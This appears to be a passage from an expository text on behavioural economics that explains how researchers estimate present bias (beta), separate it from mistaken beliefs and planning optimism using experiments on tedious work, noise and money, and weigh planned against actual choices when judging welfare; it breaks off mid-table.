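We still can't read $\beta$ off the two prices. Choosing the healthy snack means less pleasure now and better health later, and present bias changes how she weighs one against the other. Suppose the unhealthy snack gives on average $a$ dollars' worth more pleasure, and the healthy one does $b$ dollars' worth more good later. In advance, the pleasure, the health and the money are all in the future, so her price is $b-a$. On the day the pleasure is immediate and counts for $1/\beta$ times as much relative to the money, so her average price is $b-a/\beta$. The difference between the two prices gives

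$$a\left(\frac{1}{\beta}-1\right)=0.80.$$

A $\beta$ of 0.8 satisfies this if $a$ is $3.20, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 satisfies it if $a$ is $0.80.

### From prices to beta

To estimate $\beta$ itself, a researcher needs an option whose burden or pleasure comes entirely at the time of action. Unpleasant work that is paid for later is a good candidate.

Strack and Taubinsky's Proposition 4 gives the general result. Let $y$ be an option such as an hour of work, and $y^\circ$ a fallback such as no work. When planning, the person values an option together with a later payment $m$ at $h_0(y)+g(m)$. On the day, in situation $z$, she values them at $h_z(y)+g(m)$. The function $g$ is the same each time, and the researcher knows it. Let $G_0$ be the utility of the payment that would just compensate her, when planning, for taking $y$ instead of $y^\circ$, and let $G_z$ be the same quantity in situation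 $z$. If $f_z$ is the probability of each situation, then

$$\frac{h_0(y^\circ)-h_0(y)}{\sum_z f_z\,[h_z(y^\circ)-h_z(y)]}=\frac{G_0}{\sum_z f_z\,G_z}.$$

The left side compares how much the work mattered to her in advance with how much it mattered on average when the time came. The researcher can calculate the right side from her answers. For a time-consistent person with correct forecasts, the ratio is 1.

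For a present-biased person, the ratio is $\beta$. Suppose the work costs her $c_z$ in situation $z$, $\bar c$ is the average cost, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. In advance, both the work and the payment are in the future, so $\beta$ multiplies both and cancels out. She asks for $p_0=\bar c$. On the day, only the payment is still in the future, so she works if $\beta p_z$ covers $c_z$, and asks for $p_z=c_z/\beta$. Dividing the advance price by the average later price gives

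$$\frac{p_0}{\sum_z f_z\,p_z}=\frac{\bar c}{\bar c/\beta}=\beta.$$

Suppose Gina asks for $10 in advance to do an hour of data entry on a Thursday. When Thursday comes, she asks for $8 on a good day and $17 on a bad one, and good and bad days are equally common. Her average price is $12.50, so $\beta$ is 10/12.50, or 0.8. The researcher has to average the prices before dividing. If he divided $10 by each price first, he would get 1.25 and 0.59, and their average of 0.92 would hide most of her bias.

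### When prices mislead

The calculation assumes that the money is worth the same to Gina whichever option she takes, which economists call additive separability. This assumption fails if she would spend the payment on a weekend away that she would enjoy much more after a month of extra work, because her price would then reflect both the work and the weekend away.

Money also has to keep the same value to Gina whatever she learns between the two interviews. Suppose she has no present bias, and an hour's work always costs her 10 units. By Thursday she finds out whether money will be tight next month. A dollar is worth 1.5 units to her if it will be and 0.5 if it won't, and both are equally likely. In advance, a dollar is worth 1 unit on average, so she asks for $10. On the day she asks for either $6.67 or $20, an average of $13.33, so the researcher wrongly estimates a $\beta$ of 0.75. Strack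 and Taubinsky warn that this can happen when the sums are large and the interviews are far enough apart for someone's finances to change.

The researcher must also know how much Gina values extra money. Suppose instead that her utility is the square root of the payment, so four times the money is worth only twice as much to her. An hour lowers her utility by 6 units on a good day and 14 on a bad one. She wants $100 if asked in advance, and $36 or $196 if asked on the day, which average $116. If the researcher counted every dollar equally, he would estimate a $\beta$ of 0.86, although she has no bias. The error is small when the payments are small, and the researcher can use choices between lotteries to estimate how quickly the value of extra money falls.

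Even if all three assumptions hold, a ratio below 1 can come from a bad forecast. If Gina underestimated how tedious data entry is, she would ask for less in advance than on the day. She would do the same if she were present-biased, so her prices can't distinguish a bad forecast from a change in preference. Letting people do the work several times before they state their prices should reduce forecasting errors, because they learn what the work is like.

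### Seven weeks of transcription

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) used this approach. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. Some choices were about work to do immediately, and others were about work on future dates. The pay came later in both cases.

Participants chose how many tasks to do rather than naming a price, but the wages make the two equivalent. Someone planning future work adds tasks until the burden of one more equals the wage. For work today, she stops when that burden equals $\beta$ times the wage. If she chose 40 tasks for today at 20 cents each and 40 for next week at 16.6 cents each, her $\beta$ would be 16.6/20, or 0.83.

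Participants wanted to do 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, and Augenblick and Rabin estimate $\beta$ at 0.83. At that value, someone needs about 20 per cent more pay to do the work today than to agree to do it later. A steady daily discount rate would make the number of tasks rise gradually as the work moved further away. The $\beta$ formula instead predicts a drop that sets the present apart from every future date.

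In a simple case, surprises about how tiring the work is would make people do more than they planned on average. Suppose each extra task is harder in proportion to the number already done, and someone without present bias plans 30 tasks for a day on which the work may turn out half as hard as average or one and a half times as hard. She does 60 tasks on the easy day and 20 on the hard day, so she averages 40. Surprises of this kind would therefore offset the drop caused by present bias and make the bias harder to detect.

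The participants also predicted how much they would choose to work when the day came. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood no more than 24 per cent of their present bias. If the true $\beta$ is 0.83, it falls short of 1 by 0.17, and someone who foresees 24 per cent of that shortfall expects to act as if her $\beta$ were about 0.96. Her predictions are therefore close to a naive person's, so the gap between prediction and action captures most of the shift in preference.

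The experiment also found projection bias, which matters for the estimate because an advance choice may reflect how tired someone is when she makes it. Another limitation is that every payment came later than the work. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of this kind assume people have the same present bias, and the same awareness of it, for money as for effort. They ran an online experiment without this assumption. Participants chose to do 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate and predicted a difference of 10 per cent, so they foresaw more of the shift than Augenblick and Rabin's participants seem to have. How well people predict their own choices may therefore vary between studies, but participants in both experiments wanted to do less work when it was immediate.

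### Pricing work in other work

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013), the earlier experiment on tedious work, measured preferences in units of work. People divided tasks between two dates, then divided them again when the first date arrived. Each task they chose to do on the first date reduced the work left for the second. The experiment found very little inconsistency in choices about money, but considerably more present bias in choices about effort.

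Each person's revision gives only a rough estimate of $\beta$, because she may also be responding to news. The estimate is too low when this week looks harder than expected relative to next week, and too high when next week looks relatively harder. If she forecasts correctly, surprises can't all go in one direction, so her true $\beta$ must lie between the lowest and highest estimates.

Strack and Taubinsky pool estimates from different people, assuming that everyone has the same $\beta$. Even without the most extreme 20 per cent of estimates, the data are consistent with any $\beta$ from 0.66 to 1.12, a range that includes Augenblick and Rabin's estimate of 0.83 but also 1.

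Using next week's work as the unit causes the trouble, because someone can easily learn on Monday that next week will be busy. Strack and Taubinsky suggest moving the second date a year away, since little that happens in the week between an advance choice and its revision will change how someone expects to feel about an hour of work next year. The researcher could then estimate $\beta$ without money if he knew how the burden grows with the number of tasks.

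### Asking the same question on two dates

A researcher can instead try to keep a person's information and circumstances the same at both dates, which would make prices unnecessary.

Even conditions the researcher controls may differ between the two choices. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, objects that participants in the effort experiment made their first choices in a laboratory and their later ones online. The advance choice also had a much smaller chance of counting than the later one, and Halevy argues that this difference alone could lead to inconsistent choices. Any design in which a choice might not count raises a related concern, because Reddinger (2025) suggests that risk may reduce the appeal of an immediate reward more than that of a delayed one.

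Circumstances in a person's life are harder to control, but Halevy found a way to check whether they had changed. He recruited first-year students in economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend every week anyway, so collecting a later payment cost them no extra trip. Each student gave three amounts:

- $x_1$, the amount in one week that she would accept instead of $100 today;
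- $x_2$, the amount in week 5 that she would accept instead of $100 in week 4, when asked in advance;
- $x_3$, the same amount as $x_2$, when asked again in week 4.

Most research on reversals at a single date compares $x_1$ with $x_2$. If they are equal, the student's preferences are stationary, meaning that her choice doesn't depend on how far away the two payments are. If $x_1=x_3$, her preferences are time-invariant, because she answers the same immediate question the same way in both weeks. If $x_2=x_3$, her choices are time-consistent. Halevy applies this term to the choices alone, so a student who revises her choice because she has lost her job counts as inconsistent, even though she might have kept to her plan if her information had not changed.

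Any two of these equalities imply the third. So a gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ only counts as evidence that someone will depart from her plan if she is also time-invariant, which studies at a single date have to assume. If a student has $\beta$ below 1 and her circumstances don't change, she would ask for more whenever the $100 is immediate, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ would be equal and $x_2$ would be lower. The table shows what 117 students did in the main experiment, with an invented example of each pattern.

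| Which answers were equal | Example of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $103, $103, $103 | 41 |
| Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ (stationary) | $103, $103, $106 | 25 |
| Only $x_2$ and $x_3$ (time-consistent) | $103, $105, $105 | 15 |
| Only $x_1$ and $x_3$ (time-invariant) | $105, $103, $105 | 12 |
| None | $103, $104, $106 | 24 |

Sixty-one students made inconsistent choices, and 25 of these had stationary preferences. If we ignore differences of $1, which may only reflect the steps in the list, the figures become 24 out of 47, which Halevy summarises as about half. Nothing in the first-week answers of the students with stationary preferences suggested that they would change their minds. Only three of the 117 students showed the exact pattern that present bias predicts.

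The averages are also evidence against present bias. In the first week, students asked for $103.68 to give up $100 on the spot and $104.21 to give up $100 in week 4. With present bias and unchanged circumstances, the first figure should have been higher. When week 4 came, they asked for $104.92. That increase alone would fit present bias, but the students seem to have become more impatient in general between the two dates.

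Shortage of cash explains some of this. Twenty-five students took every immediate $100 on offer in at least one of the two weeks. Only four of them gave the same answer to the immediate question both times, and 18 were among the 37 students who became more impatient than they had planned to be. Someone who needs money this week has a good reason to take it now, and may not have known four weeks earlier that she would need it.

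Careless answers could explain some of the rest. A consistent student who happens to tick a different line in week 4 is counted among the 25, so we can't tell from the size of this group how many people's preferences really changed. Students may also have matched their two answers about week 4 because a coin toss would decide which one counted. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment with 59 students, who did not know that they would choose again and whose pay for the later date depended only on their last choice. The results were similar, although a smaller share of the inconsistent students was stationary (12 out of 34).

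### Twenty minutes of noise

Researchers can also find out how much present bias contributes to reversals by setting a task in which it should not cause any. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, asked students in Bologna whether they would prefer to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise through headphones that day, in two weeks or in four weeks. Students who attended all three sessions received €30, whichever date they chose.

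Everyone heard a three-minute sample, then ranked the three listening dates. A die roll set each person's date, with a 60 per cent chance of their first choice, 30 per cent of their second and 10 per cent of their third. Two weeks later, those who had not yet listened ranked the two remaining dates again.

Someone who gives less weight to later displeasure should put the noise off for as long as possible, whether she has a constant discount rate or present bias, because the noise lasts 20 minutes whenever it comes. Waiting adds no work here, whereas in the example it turned seven hours in early April into eight hours two weeks later. She should therefore choose the last date at the start, choose it again two weeks later, and never reverse her choice.

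Of the 193 people who started, 161 attended every session and listened when their turn came. Only 11 ranked the dates from last to first, while about two thirds wanted to listen immediately. Casari and Dragone could compare the plans and later choices of the 90 people who had not listened in the first session. Twenty of these, or 22 per cent, reversed their ranking of the two remaining dates. Fifty-one per cent showed some kind of reversal if we also count the other comparisons that Halevy makes, between near and distant dates and between answers to the same immediate question in two sessions.

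Wanting to get the noise over with could explain why so many wanted to listen at once, but someone who steadily dreaded it would stick to her plan. Casari and Dragone think uncertainty is a better explanation. How unpleasant 20 minutes of noise will be depends on whether someone has a headache that day or has brought something good to read. Uncertainty would explain why 44 of the 114 people who could bid for the right to revise their ranking did so. Discounting alone gives nobody a reason to pay for that right.

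Present bias may still have caused some of the reversals if people also dreaded the noise. A present-biased person who dreaded it could choose to listen in two weeks rather than today or in four weeks, then put it off again when the two weeks were up. Seven of the twenty reversals fit this description. The other thirteen do not, because they were either switches to listening sooner or made by people who had originally wanted to listen at once. Counting only these thirteen, about one person in seven reversed a plan for reasons other than present bias.

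Holding circumstances constant may not prevent such reversals. The noise, laboratory, day of the week and pay were the same each time, and the participants had heard a sample of the noise, so the participants themselves had probably changed. We can't subtract 14 or 22 per cent from the reversals in a study of snacks, because moods may affect choices about snacks more or less than choices about noise. But a researcher can include a comparable task in which present bias should have no effect and see how often the same people reverse their choices.

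### What each design can estimate

| Design | What it assumes | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a snack in advance and again on the day | People forecast correctly, but may learn anything in between | Whether a reversal is certain enough to rule out time consistency; no value of $\beta$ |
| Divide work between two nearby dates (Augenblick and colleagues) | Shocks multiply the burden of each date's work, and people share one $\beta$ | A range for $\beta$, here 0.66 to 1.12 without the most extreme estimates |
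| Divide work between now and a date a year away (Strack and Taubinsky) | News does not change the expected burden of the distant work | A single value of $\beta$ |
| Choose work now and in advance at various wages, for later pay (Augenblick and Rabin) | Money has a known, stable value that does not depend on the work, and people know how tedious the work is | A single value of $\beta$, here 0.83; with predictions, also how much of the bias people foresee |
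| Ask an immediate question on two dates and an advance question once (Halevy) | Answers contain little random error | Whether a reversal comes with a change in general impatience; no value of $\beta$ |
| Schedule one fixed unpleasant task (Casari and Dragone) | People discount later displeasure and do not dread waiting | How often people reverse for reasons other than present bias |

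## Measuring beliefs alongside plans

Gina's prices for an hour of data entry couldn't show whether she was present-biased or had underestimated how tedious the work would be. If a researcher had also asked her beforehand what she expected the work to be like, they could have compared her answer with what she said afterwards.

Manski illustrates his case for measuring expectations as probabilities with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as offered, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer will also offer half if she expects the responder to turn down less. With $10 to divide, Manski's assumptions lead to these offers:

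| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if she wants only her own money | Offer if she cares equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50 per cent for an offer of nothing to 100 per cent for $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100 per cent for $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100 per cent for $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

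Four of the six kinds of proposer offer half. Suppose the researcher also asks how likely the responder would be to accept $2.50. A proposer who holds the first belief says 75 per cent, so if she offers $5 anyway, she is giving up money she expects she could have had. A proposer who holds the second belief says 33 per cent and offers $5 whatever her preference. Knowing her belief therefore doesn't reveal her preference, and the researcher would have to watch her make a different choice to learn it.

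Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people know the true probabilities. Manski points out that even the standard axioms of rational choice imply only that a person acts as if she had some set of probabilities, which may be badly wrong. A researcher who makes a mistaken assumption about people's beliefs can then misjudge their preferences. For example, if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

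### Four late reports

Beliefs about how long a task will take matter especially for studying procrastination. Suppose four women each have until Tuesday night to finish a report that takes ten hours, which they can split between Monday and Tuesday. The burden of a day's work is the square of the hours worked, so five hours each day would be easiest overall. Each woman works four hours on Monday and six on Tuesday.

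On Sunday, a researcher asked each of them how long the report would take and how many hours she would work on Monday. Just before they started on Monday, he asked again how long the report would take.

| | Hana | Ivy | Jo | Kate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected length, asked on Sunday | 8 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| Predicted work on Monday | 4 hours | 5 hours | 4.5 hours | 5 hours |
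| Expected length, asked on Monday | 8 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| Actual work on Monday | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Actual length | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| $\beta$ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 |

Hana, an optimist, correctly predicted how much she would work on Monday but underestimated the time the report needed by two hours. Ivy estimated the report correctly but mispredicted how much she would work, because she is naive about her present bias. Had she known about it, she would have predicted four hours of work, and only a forced choice on Sunday would have shown that her preferences shifted.

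The last row comes from a simple model. Someone who believes on Monday that the report will take $L$ hours chooses her hours $h$ to minimise $h^2+\beta(L-h)^2$. Her best choice satisfies

$$h=\frac{\beta L}{1+\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{h}{L-h}.$$

A researcher who assumed that everyone knew the true length would set $L=10$ and estimate a $\beta$ of 0.67 for all four women. Using the beliefs they reported on Monday gives estimates of 4/4 for Hana, 4/6 for Ivy and 4/5 for Jo. Jo works an hour less on Monday than a faultless planner would, half of it because she underestimates the report's length and half because she is present-biased.

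Kate's case shows why the researcher has to ask twice. She gave the same answers as Ivy on Sunday and did the same work on Monday. But on Monday morning she found an old report that she thought would save her two hours. Her revision was therefore belief-driven, even though the report turned out to be useless.

These estimates depend on the assumption that burden is the square of hours. One report is also weak evidence that Hana is optimistic. If half of all such reports take six hours and half take ten, a forecast of eight hours is right on average, and Hana was unlucky rather than optimistic. To tell the difference, the researcher would have to compare her forecasts with how long many reports actually took.

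### The planning fallacy

Psychologists have found that people, like Hana, often underestimate how long things will take, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) describes research that found this fallacy in predictions about filling in tax forms and queuing for petrol.

It is puzzling that people keep underestimating how long tasks will take, even when they have done similar ones before. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people neglect what they know about how long those tasks took. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, suggest instead that optimism has a benefit. Someone who thinks a project will be easy enjoys looking ahead more but allocates the work less efficiently, and their model balances these two effects.

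We can see the trade-off in Hana's report. If she had known its length, she would have worked five hours a day, with a total burden of 25 + 25 = 50. Her actual burden is 16 + 36 = 52. On Monday, though, she expects Tuesday's burden to be 16 instead of 25. Her mistake adds 2 to her actual burden and takes 9 off the burden she expects. If she had been wrong by six hours instead of two, she would have added 18 and taken off 21. Small planning errors add little to the actual burden, so a person who cares at all about how the future looks to her is better off with a little optimism. If this is why people are optimistic, they should become more accurate when mistakes do them more harm.

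### Telling people about their own delays

Hana's plan for Monday matched what she did. Breig and colleagues show that optimism can produce the same gap between plan and action as present bias, using a model of someone who divides tasks between two evenings. Other demands on their time, such as car trouble, may arise on either evening, and the burden of each evening is the square of the total amount they have to do that evening.

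Suppose a person has ten tasks to split between Monday and Wednesday evenings, and other demands take as much time as four tasks each evening. An optimist with no present bias expects them to take only as much time as two. In the morning she plans five tasks for each evening. When four tasks' worth of other demands arrive on Monday, she does only four of her own and leaves six for Wednesday, which she still expects to be quieter. She does eight units of work on Monday and expects to do eight on Wednesday. A naive person with $\beta=0.8$ who correctly expects four units of other demands each evening also plans five tasks and does four. She does eight units of work on Monday and expects to do ten on Wednesday, but she weights Wednesday's burden by 0.8.

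An observer could tell the two women apart by asking each of them on Monday evening how busy Wednesday will be. The optimist would say two, and the present-biased woman would say four. If the optimist had realised that Wednesday would be as busy as Monday, she would have kept to five tasks.

Breig and colleagues, who credit Browning and Tobacman (2015) with a similar theoretical argument, worried that asking people to forecast their time would influence their behavior. They told people about their own past delays instead. An optimist who learns that she put off a task last week should conclude that Mondays are busier than she thought, and plan four tasks instead of five. A naive person should learn that she is present-biased. This doesn't change how much she wants to do on Monday evening, but it should make her more willing to pay to bind herself in the morning.

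In a test of this, 209 students split ten tasks between Monday and Wednesday evenings for two weeks. Each task was about a minute of moving sliders on a screen. The students chose their split on Monday morning and chose again that evening. At the start of the second week, about half of them received a neutral summary of how they had changed their split and how far they had missed their predicted bedtimes.

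Among students who received no summary, each task put off in the first week was associated with 0.33 more tasks put off in the second. Among students who received one, this association was weaker by 0.41, so it practically disappeared. These students also seem to have planned less work for Monday evening, as they would if the summary had corrected their optimism, though this estimate is less precise. The students also showed present bias. For each task they had put off, the summary increased the number of extra tasks they would do in exchange for commitment by 0.44.

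The evidence that optimism played a part is reasonable, but it comes from a small number of people. Only about 15 per cent of the students put off work in the first week, and a similar share did more on Monday than they had planned, so the average delay was close to zero. Breig and colleagues also classify the treated students who changed their allocation in the first week. They attribute 25 per cent of these cases to present bias, 39 per cent to mistaken beliefs and 21 per cent to both, with 15 per cent fitting neither. I would not rely on these shares, because they come from comparing each treated student with just one similar student who received no summary. The comparisons check whether the treated student put off less work and whether she wanted more commitment. If both results were random, like coin tosses, each of the four groups would still contain about 25 per cent of the students.

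Even accurate forecasters can appear impatient. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe perfectly patient people who judge future events from noisy but unbiased guesses. A sensible person trusts a noisy guess less, so she moves it towards what such events are usually worth. Suppose that value is zero, and that the variance of her error grows in proportion to the time $t$ until the event. The weight she puts on her guess is then

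$$\frac{1}{1+kt},$$

where $k$ is the variance of the error at $t=1$ divided by the variance of what such events are really worth. This is the same curve that makes the hungry walker give in to donuts. If $k$ is 0.25, a concert that she guesses will be worth 100 counts for 80 when it is a week away and 50 when it is four weeks away. She and a person who discounts would choose alike, but they would answer differently if someone asked how much they expected to enjoy the concert. Her answer would be lower for the later date, while the other person's would not.

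### Forecasts that allow for doubt

Ivy wrongly predicted that she would work five hours, but she may not have been sure. Most experiments on present bias ask for a single prediction and count people as naive if they fall short of it. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, give the example of someone who names the amount of work she thinks most likely, but puts only a 40 per cent chance on it and a 60 per cent chance on doing less. It would be odd to call her naive when she does less.

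One online experiment measures both participants' plans and their beliefs about what they will do. Participants choose how many screens of sliders they would like to complete in a week's time, from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and choose again when the day comes. After the first choice, they predict what they will choose on the day. They then mark every number they think they might choose and assign each a probability.

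In a pilot with 58 people, 86 per cent predicted that they would stick to their first choice but only 59 per cent did, which made participants look naive. However, when they stated the chances of each outcome, only 24 per cent were certain of what they would do, and on average they gave their own prediction a 67 per cent chance. When Coutts and Toussaert drew one outcome at random from each person's stated chances, the share of reversals was close to the actual share. The 86 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that people were overconfident, since even the best single prediction is often wrong.

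Some people still failed to foresee their later choice. Of the 16 who chose less work than before, 8 had given no chance to the amount they ended up choosing, compared with only 1 of the 34 who kept to their first choice. Even among the 14 people who expressed no doubt, 5 reversed their choice.

The pilot is too small to show how much of this is present bias. Participants wanted an average of 53.6 screens when asked in advance and 51.2 when asked on the day, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full study aims for 1,000 participants, but Coutts and Toussaert's registry entry listed no results when they last updated it in September 2025.

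A person can also expect to change her plan without expecting to give in to temptation. In one of their calculations, a woman who feels no temptation knows she will want to complete 30 screens if the work feels hard and 70 if it feels easy, and that the two are equally likely. If she has to name one number in advance, she picks 40 as a compromise, though she is certain she won't choose it on the day. Her forecast looks like an admission of weak will unless the researcher also asks what might make the work hard.

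Beliefs also help to interpret commitment. In the pilot, 36 per cent of participants paid a penny or more to remove options from their later menu. Of these, 24 per cent were certain of what they would do, the same share as among the other participants. So a person who restricts her options may still expect to follow her plan. She may want to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

### How well people state their chances

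All of this assumes that people can put numbers on their beliefs. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, asked 622 Americans to do this by telephone. Interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest household income each person thought possible in the next year, then for the percentage chance that it would fall below each of four amounts in that region.

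Seventy per cent of respondents gave usable answers to the probability questions, while only 63 per cent answered questions about their household's income over the past year. People therefore seem to have found them no more off-putting than ordinary questions about money. But only 44 per cent of those who had not finished high school gave usable answers, compared with 77 per cent of those with a college degree, so the results represent less educated people less well.

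The answers contradicted the common assumption that all households are equally uncertain about their income. An earlier study had used this assumption to infer expectations from actual incomes, with a range of about $10,900 covering the middle half of the incomes each household thought likely. In the survey, that range was at least $25,000 for 65 of the 437 people with usable answers, and the fitted range was zero for 85 others.

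Fifteen people gave the same number, somewhere between 0 and 100, for all four amounts. They probably meant that they didn't know, since their answers, taken literally, rule out any income between the lowest amount and the highest. An answer of 50 per cent can also mean "I don't know". The ranges that Manski suggests would help here, because someone who really sees an even chance might answer "45 to 55", and someone with no idea "0 to 100".

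People also report inconsistent beliefs. In Coutts and Toussaert's pilot, 19 per cent of participants gave a positive chance to an amount of work they had just left off their list of possible choices. A stated chance of zero may therefore mean only that something seemed unlikely, and some of the people who were surprised by their own choice may have rounded a small chance, such as 3 per cent, down to zero.

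People often round their forecasts, even for something as familiar as their bedtime. The students in Breig and colleagues' experiment mostly gave bedtimes on the hour or half-hour, and on average they went to bed about 38 minutes later than planned. Rounding affects an average over many nights less than it affects an estimate of one person's $\beta$. If Jo expected her report to take nine hours but said ten, the researcher would estimate her $\beta$ at 0.67 instead of 0.8.

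Errors that all go in one direction don't average out. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that people's answers depend on an uninformative default suggested by the question's design, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. Suppose the default is 50 per cent and people move a quarter of the way towards it. Someone who believes she has a 90 per cent chance of keeping her plan will report 80. If she keeps such plans 80 per cent of the time, she will look perfectly calibrated, although she is overconfident. Such an error could partly explain the good match between stated chances and reversals in the pilot. A researcher could test for this by dividing the possible outcomes into two for some people and five for others.

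### Excuses and promises

People may report whatever belief makes them look good. Kate's old report is a convenient reason for stopping after four hours, and Ivy could have made up the same story. People have less reason to make excuses on Sunday, since nobody has fallen behind yet, but the researcher needs Monday's answer too.

He can check it against later weeks. Genuine news should not lower Kate's estimate on average. If she keeps saying ten hours on Sunday and eight on Monday, and the reports keep taking ten, she isn't responding sensibly to new information. She could be making excuses or fooling herself each Monday, perhaps because optimism is pleasant.

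The researcher can distinguish these cases by correcting the belief. Suppose he shows her on Monday morning that the old report is useless. If she really believed in it, she will now work five hours. If she is Ivy and the report was just an excuse, she will still work four. Breig and colleagues' summaries worked in a similar way, and the fact that students changed their allocations suggests that some of their beliefs had been guiding what they did. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had seen those beliefs change. After reading the summary, students they classified as having mistaken beliefs did say they expected to be busier than they had said before, but the increase was not statistically significant.

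Making a forecast can also lead people to act in line with it. Breig and colleagues did not pay students for accurate predictions of their bedtimes, because a student who had predicted midnight would then have had a financial reason to go to bed at midnight. They cite Augenblick and Rabin, whose participants almost always chose an amount of work within a range they had predicted.

Coutts and Toussaert take two precautions. They pay nothing for the single prediction and at most 20 pence for the stated chances, so nobody gains much by acting to make a forecast come true. They also plan not to ask 300 of their 1,000 participants for forecasts. This gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9-percentage-point change, from a baseline of 30 per cent, in the share of people who revise their work downwards, but it could easily miss an effect half that size.

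Asking people to predict their circumstances is less likely to change what they do than asking them to predict their own behavior. Hana can't make her report shorter by predicting that it will take eight hours, although she might hurry to prove herself right. A researcher who worries that any question about the future will change what people do can ask a random half of the group only about the length of the task, and the other half about their own hours as well.

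## Deciding which preference the gap reveals

Suppose Beth repeatedly plans to go to the gym on hard Thursdays but then stays at home, and a researcher has ruled out new information, bad forecasts and forgetting as explanations. Going takes 8 units of effort and brings a health benefit of 10 later, and her $\beta$ is 0.7. On Monday she values going at 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, but on Thursday she values it at 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1. The researcher knows both rankings but can't learn from another year of records which one to call her preference.

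Suppose that on Monday Beth prefers going to the gym on Thursday to going home, but by Thursday evening she prefers going home. Someone who only wants to predict her behaviour may not need to decide which preference to honour. If he runs the gym and wants to know how many people will turn up on Thursday, he needs her Thursday preference, because it governs what she does that evening. To predict whether she will buy a non-refundable class on Monday, he needs her Monday preference and her belief about what she will do on Thursday. A friend who offers to collect Beth from work and drive her to the gym does have to decide, because he may know that she will want to go home and still not know whether driving her to the gym would be doing her a favour.

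### Siding with the plan

Economists who use the $\beta$ model to evaluate policies often take the long-run view, which favours Beth's plan, by setting $\beta$ to 1 when they measure welfare. One argument for this view is that Beth gives Thursday's effort and the later benefit equal weight on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and gives the effort more weight only on Thursday. When she plans ahead, she is also free of whatever makes her self-control lapse. People themselves often favour their plans over their actions. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to.

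Counting days is a weak argument, though. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that counting the choices people usually face might favor the short-run view instead. They add that people may appreciate their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate and concrete. On Monday Beth isn't yet feeling the effort of a hard session, and she may neglect how much it will matter to her. If she underestimates the effort, the gap is partly a misprediction, and the researcher can test for it. But she might predict her exhaustion correctly and still give it too little weight because she isn't tired yet. Asking how tired she expects to be would not detect that.

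If supporters of the long-run view reject present bias ($\beta$) because mere distance in time shouldn't matter, they also have to question long-run discounting ($\delta$). Beshears and colleagues explain that only discounting for the risk of death is easy to defend philosophically. That risk was about 0.2 per cent a year for a 40-year-old American in 1996, whereas people's saving implies a discount rate of around 5 per cent. On this argument, we should overrule many long-run plans too.

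### Siding with the action

The revealed-preference view takes Thursday's choice as Beth's preference, because she makes it with the facts in front of her and has to do the work herself. Saying on Monday that she will go doesn't commit her to anything. Anyone who overrules her on Thursday claims to know her interests better than she does, and may be overconfident or have interests of their own.

But people also act by mistake. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. An enrolment procedure can also change what people seem to prefer. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. Six months after being hired, between 25 and 43 per cent of employees were members when they had to sign up, compared with between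 86 and 96 per cent when the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. It is hard to believe that so many employees wanted to save under one procedure but not the other.

An advance choice can also be an action. If Beth pays on Monday for a Thursday class that she can't cancel, and then skips it, both paying and skipping are actions. The principle that we should respect people's choices therefore doesn't favour Thursday's choice over Monday's.

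Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking Beth which of her choices should count would not settle the matter. She would have to answer before Thursday, while the effort is still distant, so her answer would share any flaw in Monday's ranking. We would also need a reason to give this answer special authority, and asking her again would only repeat the problem. Asking her on Friday doesn't help much either. She could tell us whether she regrets staying at home, but the effort would be in the past, and she could no longer make a real choice about it.

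### Keeping what both rankings share

Bernheim and Rangel propose to say that one option is better for a person only if her choices never conflict about it. Let $C(X,d)$ be what she chooses from a set of options $X$ under conditions $d$, such as the date of the choice. Then $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if

$$y\notin C(X,d)\quad\text{for every }(X,d)\text{ in which both }x\text{ and }y\text{ are available.}$$

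This relation cannot be circular. If Beth never chose B when A was available, C when B was available, or A when C was available, she could choose nothing when offered all three. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice. The analyst doesn't need to claim that Beth has a true self who prefers exercise. If her choices are nearly consistent, he reaches nearly the same conclusions as standard economics.

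Suppose Beth can also go to a gym across town, which costs her 9 units of effort for the same benefit.

| Asked on | Near gym | Far gym | Sofa |
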